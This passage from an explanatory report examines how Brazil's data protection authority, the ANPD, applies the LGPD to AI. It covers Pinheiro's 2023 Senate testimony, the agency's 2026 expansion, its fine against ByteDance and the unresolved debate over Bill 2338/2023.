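The ANPD can impose the last two only if it has already imposed a fine, publication, blocking or deletion in the same case.

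A company reaches the cap once its Brazilian revenue passes 2.5 billion reais. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for serious infringements. For a large AI developer, an order to stop processing data or delete it is therefore a bigger threat than a single fine in Brazil. Like withdrawing consent, though, deleting data may not affect a model already trained on it. A ban on processing would still be effective against the clinics, because they process a patient's data each time they run the model.

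The ANPD cannot fine public bodies, but it can impose the other penalties on them. If a ministry used a faulty model to decide who receives a benefit, for example, the ANPD could publicise the infringement or block the data.

The ANPD can also write general rules. Article 55-J requires it to hold a public consultation and analyse the likely impact first, which is one reason its rules take so long.

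### Pinheiro's testimony to the Senate

On 16 August 2023 the Senate's Committee on Communication and Digital Law held a hearing to mark five years of the LGPD. Pinheiro spoke last, by video. The official transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), includes questions from the public, including one about how the LGPD deals with personal data in AI systems and in Pix, Brazil's instant payment system.

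Peck Pinheiro said the LGPD applies to AI systems that process personal data, because it requires transparency and security whenever anyone processes such data, with any technology. "We don't need a new law to say this," she added, and Brazil should already be carrying out the law it had.

Peck Pinheiro said that Brazil needed no new law to establish that the LGPD covers AI, but she did not say that it needed no AI law at all. Later in the speech, she told the senators that other laws could help with future problems, and that AI was one concern among several, along with cyberattacks and social media influencers.

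As evidence that the law was not working, Pinheiro cited a Grupo Daryus survey in which 80% of companies did not yet comply. The figure matches a September 2022 survey described by MundoCoop, a news outlet for cooperatives. Daryus surveyed 200 professionals across Brazil, in 16 fields and in government. 35% said their companies had partly adapted to the LGPD, and 24% said they were at an early stage. The news site STG News reports that another 12% had not started and 20% reported full compliance.

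So the 80% includes many companies that had partly complied. About a third of the companies surveyed had more than a thousand employees, so the sample represents Brazilian business poorly, since most firms there are small. Respondents also judged their own compliance, and Daryus, as a consultancy, has an interest in showing that companies need help. The survey supports the claim that compliance was patchy in 2022, but it does not establish a precise national rate, and it did not measure how companies handled personal data in AI.

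Pinheiro cited a second survey, in which Instituto iStart examined 30 companies in eight sectors and found that apps, streaming services, online shops and games still lacked warnings and technical barriers for minors. Senado Federal minutes of another hearing on AI list her as the institute's president, so this evidence came from her own organisation.

### Education as well as punishment

Her main proposal was a national education campaign, aimed first at children, adolescents and older people. She cited the United Kingdom, which she said had started with children and then moved on to older people, data protection officers and other adults. She said Brazil's ANPD had six guides on its website, but she doubted that the public knew the site existed.

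She based her proposal on Article 14, which requires controllers to explain their processing in a way that children can understand, with audiovisual material where appropriate. Companies and public bodies that handle children's data should therefore already be producing such material at their own expense, so she told the senators that the problem was the will to act as well as the budget.

Peck Pinheiro argued that a country can educate, punish or do both, but cannot enforce a law if it does neither. She called for inspections and fines alongside education, and for the ANPD to regulate the security measures in Article 46. Without such rules, she said, public bodies found it hard to require encryption or anonymisation in their tenders. The rules would also help with AI purchases, since a hospital buying a diagnostic model could write a recognised standard into the contract.

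This emphasis follows from her work as coordinator of the CNPD's education group. The group had advised on children's data, and in May 2023 the ANPD published a formal statement accepting that controllers can use the ordinary legal bases for such data, not just parental consent, provided that the child's best interests prevail. At the hearing, Pinheiro called the statement very important and asked whether the organisations concerned had even heard of it.

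Public education would help more with some uses of AI than with others. Article 20 provides for a review only on request, so it doesn't help a customer who doesn't know she can contest a refused loan. But even a person who knows her rights can't object to a developer copying her old posts if she never finds out about it, so the regulator has to rely mainly on inspections to oversee the use of training data.

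### What Mendes and Bioni asked for

Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor who worked on the first draft of the LGPD, told the same hearing that Brazil could not protect fundamental rights without also regulating AI. She had been rapporteur of the commission of jurists that drafted Bill 2338/2023, so she was partly defending her own work.

She argued that AI causes harms that data protection was not designed to address. Recommendation systems affect which opinions people come across. Newcomers struggle to compete with companies that have huge datasets. Algorithms can discriminate based on historical data, including non-personal data. The LGPD does little about the first two harms, and it helps with the third only if someone processes personal data.

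Pinheiro and Mendes can both be right. Pinheiro was asked whether the LGPD covers AI, and it does, but Mendes's examples show that it doesn't cover everything about AI that needs regulating. They would disagree only if Pinheiro thought enforcing the LGPD would make an AI law unnecessary, which she did not say.

Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil, also wanted an AI law, but he put more weight on the regulator's resources. He said the ANPD needed a budget large enough to make it independent and its own recruitment for specialist staff. He also wanted it to enforce data protection law against public bodies. Otherwise, he argued, data protection would become "elitist", because the people who most need it must hand over their data to get a cash transfer or a student loan.

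In her speech, Pinheiro described public bodies mostly as teachers and buyers of technology, while Bioni saw them as data controllers that the ANPD should inspect. His point is more pressing for AI because a model that wrongly denies benefits hurts people who can't go to another provider, and the ANPD can't fine the public body that runs it.

Waldemar Ortunho, then president of the ANPD, agreed with Bioni about funding. His staff were completing about one inspection a month and one rule every two or three months, which he called too slow. Pinheiro was right that companies can pay for educational videos, but paying for the engineers the regulator needs to examine their models would compromise its independence.

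### The agency in late 2026

The ANPD began as part of the president's office and became a separate public body at the end of 2022. In September 2025 the federal government turned it into a regulatory agency, the status Ortunho had asked for at the hearing. The ANPD also became responsible for enforcing the ECA Digital, a new law on protecting children online.

The agency is now much larger, and Lobato reports a staff of about 500. Its department for technological innovation grew from 17 people in April 2026 to 43 by September. The department's laboratory is setting up an AI centre to give the agency the equipment and trained staff to analyse AI systems itself. The agency has open cases about the use of personal data to train generative AI, and it is monitoring models that make sexualised images of people without their consent.

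The agency is also running a sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies test their systems with the regulator. Three companies, in medical diagnosis, transport and security for the financial sector, are working on how to make automated decisions transparent and explainable under Article 20. The trial could provide evidence of which explanations companies can actually produce, which the agency's consultation could not provide.

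The ANPD's rulemaking has not kept up. Its records show that in December 2024 it put AI on its agenda for 2025 and 2026. By its count, it had finished one of the agenda's 19 actions, which was to produce guidelines for national data protection policy. Seventeen were under way. It had not started on the remaining one, the legal basis for credit protection, which matters to any bank that uses a model to score its customers.

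The security rules that Pinheiro asked for in 2023 are still unfinished. Slides that the ANPD showed to the lower house in December 2025 list them, along with rules on impact reports, as carried over from its 2023–2024 agenda. Congress may address part of this. Senado Notícias' *CCT aprova projeto que amplia medidas de proteção de dados pessoais* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved a bill clarifying the agency's role in enforcing security standards and penalising leaks of sensitive information. The bill still had to pass another committee.

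The agenda proposed for 2027 and 2028 has 17 themes, including generative AI. The staff who write rules on these themes will also have to work on the ECA Digital, so a bigger agency may not produce AI rules faster.

### The TikTok fine

The ANPD's record on punishment is stronger. On 25 August 2026 it fined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, 153.7 million reais over its handling of children's and adolescents' data. The ANPD (2026) found five violations. ByteDance had processed minors' data without a valid legal basis and failed to take effective steps to prevent this, both in the feed that anyone can watch without an account and in account registration. It also could not show that its safeguards worked.

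The total is about three times the cap for one infringement, which is possible because the cap applies to each infringement separately. The maximum for five infringements was 250 million reais, and ByteDance was fined a little over 60% of that. It also had to delete the data it had collected unlawfully and could appeal to the agency's board within ten working days.

ByteDance also committed to a compliance plan. Accounts of users under 16 will start with the strictest privacy settings, and only a parent or guardian can approve changes to them. The feed shown to people without an account will have no advertisements in Brazil and very little personalisation.

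The case concerned children's data rather than AI, but its reasoning also applies to AI. A developer that trains a model on minors' posts also needs a valid legal basis and evidence that its filters work, and the ANPD has shown that it will punish a large foreign company for lacking them. The decision is also consistent with Pinheiro's position three years earlier, when she complained about missing barriers for minors and called for fines.

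While a model is being trained, a timely order is more useful than a larger fine two years later. The regulator issued its emergency order against Meta six days after Idec's complaint, but more than a year and a half passed between the 2024 technical note that set out the violations and the fine.

### What Bill 2338/2023 would add

The bill would extend the ANPD's role beyond personal data. The 2023 version left the choice of authority to the government because, as Mendes explained at the hearing, Congress could not constitutionally create a new body. The ANPD wanted the role and argued in *PL 2338* (2024), its comments on a draft, that it was well placed to lead because data protection already covers both the public and the private sector.

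A Senate draft of June 2024 gave the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, a role in overseeing AI. According to *Brazil*, a report on the draft by the legal news service DataGuidance, the ANPD would coordinate a national system for regulating AI and make the rules consistent in sectors without a regulator. The Senate approved a later version on 10 December 2024, which FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, analysed for its members.

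A legal opinion for Data Privacy Brasil (2025) describes the arrangement as a central authority working alongside sectoral ones, such as the central bank, which would regulate AI in banking. The central authority would set common parameters and act as "residual regulator" where no sectoral agency exists. The opinion raises a possible conflict between these two roles, since the same body would regulate some sectors directly while setting parameters for the agencies that regulate the others.

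Opponents don't think the ANPD has the right expertise. A presentation to the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house, argued that most AI applications involve no personal data. It proposed that ministries regulate sectors that have no agency, and that the members of the system elect one of their own as coordinator every two years.

The objection has some force for a model that controls a factory or forecasts the weather, but much less for hiring, credit and public benefits, where AI is used to judge individuals and the LGPD already applies. A coordinator that changed every two years would also have to rebuild its expertise each time, while the ANPD is building a permanent technical staff. The better argument against the ANPD is its workload. It has 18 unfinished actions on its agenda and a new law on children to enforce. Ortunho himself told the senators in 2023 that any extra duties would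 require more people and money.

The lower house has not decided which body should regulate AI. Its 2025 hearings left open whether to create a new regulator or strengthen the ANPD and Anatel, the telecommunications agency, according to a summary by Data Privacy Brasil (2025). In June 2026 the president of the house, Hugo Motta, said that the text was still being drafted and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

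In her 2023 testimony, Pinheiro took no position on who should lead. She wanted the ANPD to work with Anatel and the ministries on education, which is compatible with either model. She returned to the Senate by video on 1 July 2024 for a hearing on the bill, and Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) lists her as a member of the National Cybersecurity Committee. Her attendance does not show whether she supported or opposed the ANPD's proposed role.
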